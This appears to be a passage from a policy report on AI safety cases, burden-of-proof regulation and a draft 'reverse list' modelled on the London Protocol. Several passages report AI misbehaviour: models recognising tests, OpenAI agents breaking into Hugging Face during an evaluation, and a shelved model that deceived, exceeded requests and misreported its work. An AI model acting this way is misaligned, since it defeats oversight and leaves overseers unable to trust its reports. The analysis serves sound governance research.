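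The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorised one. Export controls do rest on a statute, but they govern what foreigners may obtain, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans. The motive for the action against Anthropic is disputed. Transformer suspects that it owed more to the administration's long feud with the company than to fear of the model, while Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same.

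The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish it. According to Conner, the framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders could not say which models it covered. Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. That would be more accountable but would also return the burden of proof to the government.

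The administration has since added a second set of voluntary commitments, in an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what those auditors should check. A company can meet both deadlines without showing that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

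## Can AI developers show that a model is safe?

Developers can sometimes show that a model is too weak to cause a particular kind of disaster. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, nobody yet knows how to show with much confidence that it won't. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers would work as a ban if no evidence could meet that burden.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The regulator sets a goal, and the company must argue that its own design meets it. This flexibility suits AI, where a detailed technical rule could be out of date within months.

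*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer could write a safety case. The developer starts with the claim that its system will not cause a catastrophe, and breaks this down into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. It then describes who will use the system, what safeguards surround it and how long it will operate. The developer must argue, with evidence for each step, that the probability of a catastrophe during that time is below the highest acceptable level, for which the paper gives 0.1 per cent as an example. Because a company may run millions of copies of a model at once, the developer also has to consider what the copies could do together as well as what each could do alone.

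A safety case covers only the setting it describes. Suppose a developer makes a safety case for using a model as a question-answering chatbot for one year. That case doesn't cover the same model once a customer lets it run a factory, and the developer needs a new assessment to continue into a second year.

Clymer and colleagues also want someone to write an opposing "risk case", so that the system is in effect on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. An opposing case still seems worthwhile for AI, because a developer that chooses its own argument has little reason to look hard for flaws in it.

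### Weak models and strong models

The simplest argument a developer can make is inability, that the model couldn't cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. If the model could, the developer can argue from control, that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that although the model could cause the catastrophe, it behaves reliably enough not to. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned their trust.

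Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models become more powerful. They rated a range of example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three.

OpenAI can no longer argue that its model Astra is safe because it is incapable of serious cyberattacks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown software flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, with little human direction. Any case for releasing it safely has to rest on safeguards and on the model's own behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate than a lack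 of capability.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that nobody without training in biology could get meaningful help from its model in making a biological weapon. The setting is a public chatbot that will operate for a year, and the threshold is a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in that time. Adapted from Clymer and colleagues, the inability argument has six steps:

1. A "red team", a group of specialists who think like attackers, lists the ways someone could misuse the model if it had no safeguards.
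2. The team designs safer substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do them can't help with the real thing.
3. The model fails these tasks, even after the developer gives it extra training on how to do them.
4. That extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model won't gain the ability during the year.
6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to misuse the model as real users will be.

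The third step is a test result, which an outside evaluator could repeat. A developer could support the fourth by showing that the same kind of training reliably brings out other skills, and the fifth by retesting the model after every update. The second step is harder to support because a model that fails a task alone might still help a person complete it, so some tests should involve novices working with the model.

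The sixth step is the weakest. Clymer and colleagues concede that it could be difficult to justify, because no red team will think of everything. Users can also connect a model to other software that makes it more capable, and a small team is unlikely to find the best combination before millions of users do. The developer can argue that such improvements will be small, but that is a forecast. It can also promise to watch for them and reassess, but then the case might fail after the model is in use.

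Some invented numbers show how much the weakest step matters. Suppose reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each of the first five steps and 90 per cent confident in the sixth. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

0.99⁵ × 0.90 ≈ 0.86.

Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe during the year is zero if the argument is sound and 1 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk is then 14 per cent of 1 per cent, or about 0.14 per cent, and the developer fails. If better evidence raises confidence in the sixth step to 99 per cent, the risk falls to about 0.06 per cent and the developer passes.

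The result depends on the 90 per cent and the 1 in 100, which are both judgements rather than test results. A reviewer who changed either one could reverse the decision. Under the stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons, even the improved case would miss by a factor of nearly 60.

Nuclear engineers also work with very small probabilities. According to Wasil and colleagues, American reactor designs must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate such a figure from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Raman and colleagues recommend safety margins, which would help with this uncertainty, but they also warn that a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for the risk it poses.

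### What each kind of evidence can establish

Wasil and colleagues divide the technical evidence into behaviour, internals and training, and add evidence about how the developer runs its business.

The most familiar evidence that a model is safe is its behaviour in tests. This evidence becomes more convincing with more, and more varied, tests, and when testers try to make the model misbehave. Its main weakness is that tests can miss rare failures. If a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a rate below 0.1 per cent, and about 300,000 to support one below 1 in 100,000. Even at that lower rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day could fail nearly ten times a day, though most failures would not be catastrophes.

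This arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues call a mismatch between the two "distribution shift". For example, a model's users may together put more effort into getting round its safeguards than the developer's testers did. The model could then fail soon after release, however many tests it had passed without a failure.

Evidence about a model's internals could help where tests can't. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing and why, and Wasil and colleagues propose a way to check the tools they use. Someone trains one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only when there are signs that a supervisor is paying attention. The developer then has to tell the two apart using cases in which they behave identically. A harder version uses a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive. Passing would be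 good evidence that the tools can detect this kind of deception, but they might still miss deception that arises by accident in a much larger model.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument that a model is safe. They also found few mathematical proofs of safety properties for the most capable models. Such a proof would be powerful evidence, but only for the exact property it covers, and it is hard to define a property like "will not help a terrorist" mathematically.

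Evidence about training covers the data and methods used to train the model. A developer might show that it changed the training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons. This supports the claim that the model lacks an ability, but someone still has to test whether the change worked. Wasil and colleagues hope for systems that are safe by design, with built-in guarantees that today's leading models lack.

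The assumptions in a safety case depend on the developer's own practices, including its information security, safety culture and emergency plans. For example, an argument based on monitoring fails if a thief can copy the model and run it elsewhere. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Disclosing the six incidents counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because a company that finds and reports its problems is safer than one that doesn't look, but it is also evidence that OpenAI's models did not behave as intended on six occasions.

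### When a model recognises a test

All behavioural evidence is weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues cited evidence that models sometimes recognised tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

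In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents with that aim presumably know, or at least suspect, that someone is testing them.

If a model can recognize when it is being tested, this weakens the argument that it is trustworthy more than the argument that it is unable to cause harm. The model can appear trustworthy just by behaving well in the tests it recognizes, but to appear unable it would have to fail tasks on purpose. Clymer and colleagues regard failure even after extra training on worked examples as strong evidence that the ability really is missing. Developers therefore most need evidence about a model's internals when they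 can't establish its safety by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities.

### What laboratories have published

Researchers had written mostly outlines of safety cases before any company published a full one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended using safety cases both for companies' own decisions and for government regulation, but said that more had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform either. Britain's AI Security Institute then produced templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

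In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe on its own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. A safety case needs this kind of outside review, which assesses the reasoning separately from the conclusion. But Anthropic had released the model months earlier, so the report could not have influenced the decision to release it.

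Most readers can't check claims like these. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at a leading machine learning conference, distinguishes reporting a model's test score from concluding that the model is safe enough. To check one common type of claim, an outsider would need the training settings, an earlier version of the model, the evaluation software, and the reward model that scored its answers during training. Companies almost never release the last two. A regulator with legal powers could demand all four, so this lack of access is easier to fix than the gaps in the science.

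A company's definitions can also vary between its own policies. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models that fall under the EU AI Act, and its older Preparedness Framework to its own decisions about severe risks. It says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A statement that a model's risk is acceptable therefore means little unless the company says which definition it used.

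### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

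IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to report accurately what it had done. This is a particular problem for a safety case, because people who supervise an AI agent often rely on its own account of its work.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop a valuable product. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, credits OpenAI's researchers with raising the concerns. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The press reports rely on the company's statement and the Journal's story, so they don't independently confirm how badly the model did on the tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

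The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI accepts the burden of proof, because its tests found bad behaviour. A company that presumed its models safe until tests showed otherwise would also have stopped. A model with inconclusive test results would be a harder case.

OpenAI had come closer to accepting the burden in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for caution. The company paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs and tests could "establish more evidence of alignment". A lack of evidence was enough to delay that run, but no outsider had to agree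 before it could start, so OpenAI could lower its own standard at any time.

### Evidence before and after training

Before training begins, a safety case has to rely on plans, forecasts and tests of smaller models. Those tests are least informative when a larger model gains an unexpected ability, and a rule about training is meant to guard against such abilities.

After training, the developer can test the model itself, but staff may already be using it. Clymer and colleagues count internal use as deployment, so it needs its own safety case.

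The two stages overlap more than most proposed laws assume. Developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text first, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Testers can therefore examine the model before reinforcement learning starts and at intervals afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier run of this kind. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents. A regulator could use the same checkpoints, and would have much better evidence than it could get before any training.

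Feakins and colleagues think most research on AI safety cases starts too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the careful decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. AI developers, the researchers say, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues would rather start the case before development, when managers can still reject a risky design, such as one that makes the model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow.

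They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. This is a serious risk when a company has already paid for a training run. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, argues that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting it throughout development. Both sides would presumably agree that a case written in the week before launch is of little use.

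### Progress since 2023

Miotti admitted in 2023 that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety, but some of the criteria on Miotti's list were at least measurable. For instance, a developer might have to show that getting around its model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Other criteria were much further from being achievable, such as showing that the developer was aware of every fact the model contained.

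Developers now have a format for arguing that a model is safe, some templates, and at least one published report with an outside review. They can make a reasonable inability argument for a weak model and say which step they are least sure of. Tests have also become good enough at finding problems to stop a release. But finding problems is easier than showing that there are none, and the models have become more capable. In 2024 researchers expected developers to use the inability argument first, but by September 2026 it no longer covered cyberattacks for OpenAI's leading model.

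OpenAI makes an admission similar to Miotti's. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in showing that its models are safe, so this concession deserves weight.

A regulator that required safety cases today could expect usable ones for many weaker models. For the strongest models, it would have to either accept expert judgement in place of much of the proof or refuse approval, as a dumping authority must when a waste is too poorly described to assess.

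## How far does the ocean dumping precedent carry over to AI?

The dumping precedent carries over fairly well to settings where a safer AI system could do the same job. It carries over badly to training the most capable models, because nobody can test a model before it exists and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

Writers on AI governance usually look to precedents other than ocean dumping. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that they draw on nuclear and aviation agencies, the UN's climate science panel and arms control treaties, among others. Searches found no published comparison with the London Protocol, so the draft list below is this report's own analysis, not an established view.

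*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) comes closest to applying the dumping precedent to AI. It argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It cites a clause in the 1992 OSPAR treaty that required states wanting to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. Druzin and colleagues would similarly keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. This standard is much stricter than the London Protocol's, which requires enough information to make a proper assessment. Probably no developer of a leading model could meet the stricter standard. Druzin and colleagues concede that interpreting the precautionary principle as a reversal of the burden of proof has not yet won enough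 international support.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, treats precedents as evidence that governments can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work. The Protocol is likewise good evidence that governments can agree on a reverse list and issue permits under it, but not that such a list would work for AI.

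### A draft reverse list for AI

These clauses adapt the Protocol's main provisions, as they appear in the IEA Database Project's copy of the treaty. "Deploy" here includes a company's own use of a model.

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or deploy such a model, unless it belongs to a listed category and has a permit.
2. The listed categories are models that repeat a permitted design at no larger scale, models that outside testers have found to lack a published set of dangerous capabilities, models built for one stated use, and models that stay inside a secure laboratory for safety research.
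3. The authority must refuse a permit if it determines that an existing, smaller or narrower system could do the job without undue risks or disproportionate costs.
4. Nobody may continue training or deploy a model that is too poorly characterised for a proper assessment of its potential effects.
5. The parties can add or remove a category by a two-thirds vote, and the authority can suspend one immediately.

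The threshold in the first clause limits what the prohibition covers, as the definition of dumping does in the Protocol. Without it, spam filters and chess programs would be illegal until somebody listed them. A regulator can also check before training starts whether a system would cross the threshold, because developers have to plan how much computation they will use.

But computation is only a stand-in for danger. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* cites compute thresholds as an example of legal wording that can miss its purpose, and *Certified Safe* lists weak thresholds among five main challenges for approval regulation. Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computation to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years. It would then fall outside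 the law without being any safer. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring many more companies under the law.

### Computation, capability or use

A reverse list needs categories that stay the same long enough for people to apply them. Dredged mud is still much the same as it was in 1996, even if its contaminants vary. But "a general-purpose language model" covers both systems from a few years ago that could barely write a program and current systems that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software.

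Listing by capability comes closest to what regulators care about, but a developer can only measure capabilities once there is a model to test. Regulators could therefore use the category for models without dangerous capabilities to permit a model's release, but not the start of its training. Listing by capability would also be unfamiliar to most legislators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions, concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where existing law already forbids the underlying conduct. Only a handful of the jurisdictions had prohibitions based on capability.

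An advantage of listing by use is that judges and inspectors understand uses such as weather forecasting. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain, supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models want to put the burden on developers and leave users free. A list of uses works well for narrow models but poorly for general-purpose ones, because a customer can use a permitted writing assistant for a purpose that nobody listed.

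Using a different criterion at each stage would probably work best. Permission to train would depend on a model's computation and design, permission to release it on its tested capabilities, and permission to deploy it in sensitive settings such as power grids on how it would be used. The main route to a training permit would then be the category for repeated designs, which would let developers rebuild what they already have. A larger or new kind of model would need an amendment to the list.

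### Could an existing system do the job?

The alternatives test works best when applied to a specific use. Suppose an electricity company wants a general-purpose AI agent to reroute power after a fault. If a simple program that chooses among a few hundred switching plans would do nearly as well, and engineers can check every plan in advance, the authority should refuse the agent a permit. Many such cases would arise. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

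The alternatives test works much less well for training a general-purpose model. An authority can list the other ways for a port to get rid of a known quantity of mud, but a developer can't list all the jobs its next model will do. Developers also usually build a new model to do things existing models can't, so the most capable models would pass the test most easily, and those may be the most dangerous.

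An authority could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to name its intended uses and issuing a permit only for those. A company that said it wanted to design new antibiotics would have to explain why a specialised chemistry model wouldn't be enough. Developers would presumably object that customers later discover many of the best uses of a general-purpose model.

### When is a model too poorly characterised?

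Annex 2's description of waste adapts well to AI. A model's origin is its training data and methods, and its amount is the number of copies that will run. Toxicity corresponds to dangerous capabilities. Persistence depends on whether the developer could withdraw the model later, which it could not do reliably after publishing the weights. An authority could treat a model as too poorly characterised to assess if the developer withheld any of this information, if outside testers had not examined the model without its safeguards, or if someone had changed it substantially since the tests.

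Under this rule, a company would gain nothing by keeping testers out.

Taken literally, however, the rule would forbid every training run, because a developer has no model to test before training begins, whereas a port can send samples of its mud to a laboratory before dumping it. The authority would have to approve a plan first and then apply the rule at checkpoints during training. *Certified Safe* also recommends using checkpoints to find out how predictable a model's progress is.

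Models also change after testing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that companies along the distribution chain can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and either can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new permit. Requiring one for every small update would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring one for only a few updates would let a developer get a permit for a weak version and strengthen it later.

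Finally, it is hard to know which effects to test for with AI. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and have established ways to measure it. AI testers tend to study the disasters that people have already imagined. Banks also ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Who would amend the list, and how fast?

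The Protocol's procedure for changing its list would be slow for AI, because it requires six months' notice before a vote, and an amendment usually takes effect 100 days after the vote. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that pace, training computation would nearly triple between the proposal and the amendment taking effect, even if the vote took place as soon as the notice period ended.

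The draft therefore lets the authority suspend a category at once but requires a vote to add one. Suspending a harmless category delays some products, but adding a dangerous one could be impossible to undo if a developer publishes a model's weights. Each addition could also expire after, say, two years unless the parties renewed it, so that categories would not stay on the list without review, as permitted wastes tend to under the Protocol.

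The right to opt out causes a more serious problem. Opting out did little harm when three parties rejected the removal of sewage sludge from the list of permitted wastes. But if the United States or China rejected the removal of a dangerous kind of model from a similar list for AI, the removal would not apply in one of the countries where it mattered most. Yet without a right to opt out, neither government would likely join a treaty in which countries with no leading AI companies could outvote it.

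A national regulator could change its list in weeks. But each country would then have its own list, and developers could move to the country with the most lenient one.

### Where dumping and AI are alike

A port saves money by dumping waste at sea while a fishing community bears part of the risk. Similarly, an AI company earns revenue while the public bears part of the risk of a cyberattack. In both cases, the harm is uncertain and the applicant usually knows the most about it. This is a good reason to make AI developers produce the evidence. Druzin and colleagues go further and say that developers should fully understand the threat from their products, but a developer can know more about its model than anyone else and still understand it poorly.

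The number of applicants is also manageable. Unreported activity may be easier to detect in both cases because a barge has to load at a port and a very large training run needs a data centre. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies supplying the computing power might notice a run that a developer had not reported. The similarity is weaker after training. They argue that a drug that fails its trials is unlikely to do much damage sitting on a shelf, but a thief could copy and use a model that failed its safety tests.

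The most important similarity between ocean dumping and AI is that both need a default for when evidence is missing. The reasons for making polluters bear the burden of proof apply at least as well to AI whenever the possible harm is large and a safer system costs little more.

### A shrinking practice and a growing industry

Governments gave up little by adopting the reverse list because they had already banned the dumping of industrial waste, and most of that waste could be disposed of elsewhere.

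AI companies are in the opposite position. According to *Certified Safe*, investment in training leading models had been doubling every nine months by 2024. Also, the most a port can gain from dumping mud at sea is what it would cost to take the mud ashore. The gain from a model that could do work no existing system can do has no such limit, so both the case for permitting it and the pressure to do so can keep growing.

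The 1996 agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a reverse list for an industry that is still expanding. Carbon dioxide storage, a new industry with government support, is the closer parallel. The parties added it to the list at their first meeting, and a list of permitted AI activities might grow just as readily.

### Would rivals carry on?

A country gains little by being the only one to dump its mud at sea, but it may gain a great deal by being the only one to build a more powerful AI system. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or hold back. These invented figures show what one of them gains or loses:

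| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| Race | 4 | −3 |

This government does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If both governments reason this way, both end up at −3, although both would have preferred 0.

A penalty of 5 for racing would reduce its payoff to −1 or −8, making holding back the better choice in both cases. The Protocol has no such penalty. Its compliance group can only make recommendations, and under Article 27 a party can leave with a year's notice once it has belonged for two years. Few governments would leave just to dump more mud, but a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might well leave an AI treaty with similar terms.

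The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the governments believe AI to be. If each thought its own system might cause a catastrophe at home, racing alone might be worth −1 instead of 4. Each would then hold back as long as it was confident the other was doing the same, so inspections might be enough without a penalty.

Dumping rules do some good even when many countries ignore them. Mead (2021), in *The Ocean Is Not a Dumping Ground*, says the system is piecemeal because countries apply and follow the rules unevenly, but each country that complies still keeps its own waste out of the sea. For the worst AI risks, one exception could be enough to cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to support a prohibition, compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons.

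The objection that rivals will carry on is therefore strong against a national ban on training but weaker against rules on use, because a country that keeps an unreliable agent out of its power grid is safer whatever its rivals do. Strict rules in one country also don't always lower standards elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell recall that European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the American approach.

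### If nobody can prove safety

Critics say that reversing the burden of proof amounts to a ban, because no one knows what a proof of safety would look like. This is a fair criticism of the standard that Druzin and colleagues propose. It applies less to the draft list, which, like the Protocol, asks for an adequate description and an acceptable risk. Many weaker models could meet this standard. The critics are largely right about the strongest models, and the list's supporters should admit that it would stop some training runs.

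The opposite demand, for evidence of harm before regulating, has the same flaw. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom's SB 1047 veto message, which called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a letter from members of Congress who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Legislators who wait for evidence of a catastrophe may not get it until one happens. The paper also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI isn't meaningful because there are no past data. They may be right, but the lack of data is a reason to choose carefully between allowing and prohibiting by default, and it doesn't favour either.

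AI regulators could start with something easier than requiring approval in advance. Carpenter and Ezell describe how American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and only later required approval beforehand. AI regulators could similarly use registration and incident reports to learn what to test for. The drawback, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the most severe risks might be hard to escape once they had materialised.

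If regulators issue permits on thin evidence, with more studies to follow, they may also wait years for those studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Would a permit system favour large companies?

Carpenter and Ezell expect large companies to cope better with heavy reporting requirements, and they think approval regulation may work best when an industry has few firms. A regulator might therefore come to find a concentrated industry convenient.

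The draft list would make this worse. The category for repeated designs helps companies that already have a permit. The alternatives test could protect them from competition, since an established company could tell the authority that its own model already does what a newcomer's would do.

The computation threshold would exempt most small developers, though not a start-up trying to match the leaders. The authority could also ignore an existing model unless customers could get it at a similar price, and public laboratories could do some of the testing for companies without large safety teams. These measures would reduce but not remove the advantage.

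### The cost of delay

Delay can also do harm. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts the certainty of AI's benefits with the lack of consensus about existential risk. A similar argument arises under the dumping treaties over marine carbon removal. Columbia Law School's *Climate Governance under the London Convention and Protocol* (2025) draws on the opinions of three international courts to argue that the parties should weigh potential benefits as well as risks and should not let precaution unduly delay climate action.

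Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, and a safety review delays it by six months. During the delay, 500 people die whom the model would have saved. To be worthwhile, the review must lower the chance of a disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points if the disaster would kill a million people, or by more than 5 points if it would kill 10,000.

How far the precedent carries over depends heavily on the size of the possible disaster, so better estimates would help. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would give regulators a reason to review some models at length and approve others quickly, though it would not show how likely those risks are.

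### Would the US Constitution allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model counts as speech, requiring a permit to release it looks like a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to make a model but not the model's weights. They discuss a 1990s case in which a programmer named Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that covered his encryption software. A district court accepted that software could be speech. By their account, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version written for machines, because it communicates nothing to other people. Weights also seem to communicate nothing to other people. But the case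 never reached the Supreme Court and isn't binding, so another court could disagree.

Even if courts treated models as speech, Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive, because a licensing process can include enough procedural safeguards for developers. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

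The alternatives test may be the part of the draft list most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Officials could not stop a new newspaper on the ground that the town already had one, and a judge who saw models as a form of expression might apply the same reasoning to a new model.

Ordinary administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher say that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great importance. Courts also no longer follow the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* predicts that agency decisions will be easier to challenge as a result. It would be better for Congress to give an agency express power to amend the list within stated limits than to write every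 category into the statute, which would make the list very hard to update. Mark and Scher warn that even normal agency procedure may be too slow for AI, and they say the law should specify when a developer becomes entitled to proceed.

### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put less weight on controlling models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing the risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

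They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The draft list is open to both criticisms, because the threshold slows the development of new capabilities and the alternatives test can favour whatever is already in place. Their example of the second mistake is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A properly applied alternatives test should avoid that mistake, because the authority would have to count the deaths that human drivers cause.

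The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. Few people would have wanted a reverse list for the uses of electricity, with each new appliance illegal until governments voted to allow it. If AI is mostly like electricity, a list of prohibited uses and good safety standards would be better than a reverse list.

But resilience only helps with harms people can recover from, and building it takes time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. A permit could also support resilience by requiring a developer to give hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access to a model, so that they could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before the model is released.

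They are also interested in reforming the regulator. They note that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, and they ask how to make testing faster. An AI authority would face the same question, and could start by building its test facilities before it received any applications.

### The case for a prohibition

Other critics would find the draft list too permissive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that there had been few attempts to draft concrete international rules. By 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten had a growing number of proposals to review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

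The strictest of these would deny a developer permission for the most powerful systems, however good its application. Their supporters think we might not recover from the first serious mistake, so a regulator could not learn from experience as drug regulators did. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a reason to take the argument seriously, though it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought such a catastrophe was.

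For training runs that remain legal, these drafts work partly like permit systems. Under *Article IV* of the annotated draft treaty, an international agency may monitor declared runs and extend its reviews with no fixed limit, although governments can appeal. The agency can pause a run only if it sees worrying abilities, but the pause then lasts until it considers the run safe, so any remaining doubt counts against the developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also have inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist, which would be a small reverse list.

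For research, the drafters returned to a prohibition list. *Article VIII* restricts work on better methods for creating leading models, on training spread across many ordinary computers, and on some advances in making AI chips, among other subjects. A reverse list would have made every unlisted idea in computer science illegal to study. Even the narrower prohibition list would probably run into the First Amendment problem that Mark and Scher describe.

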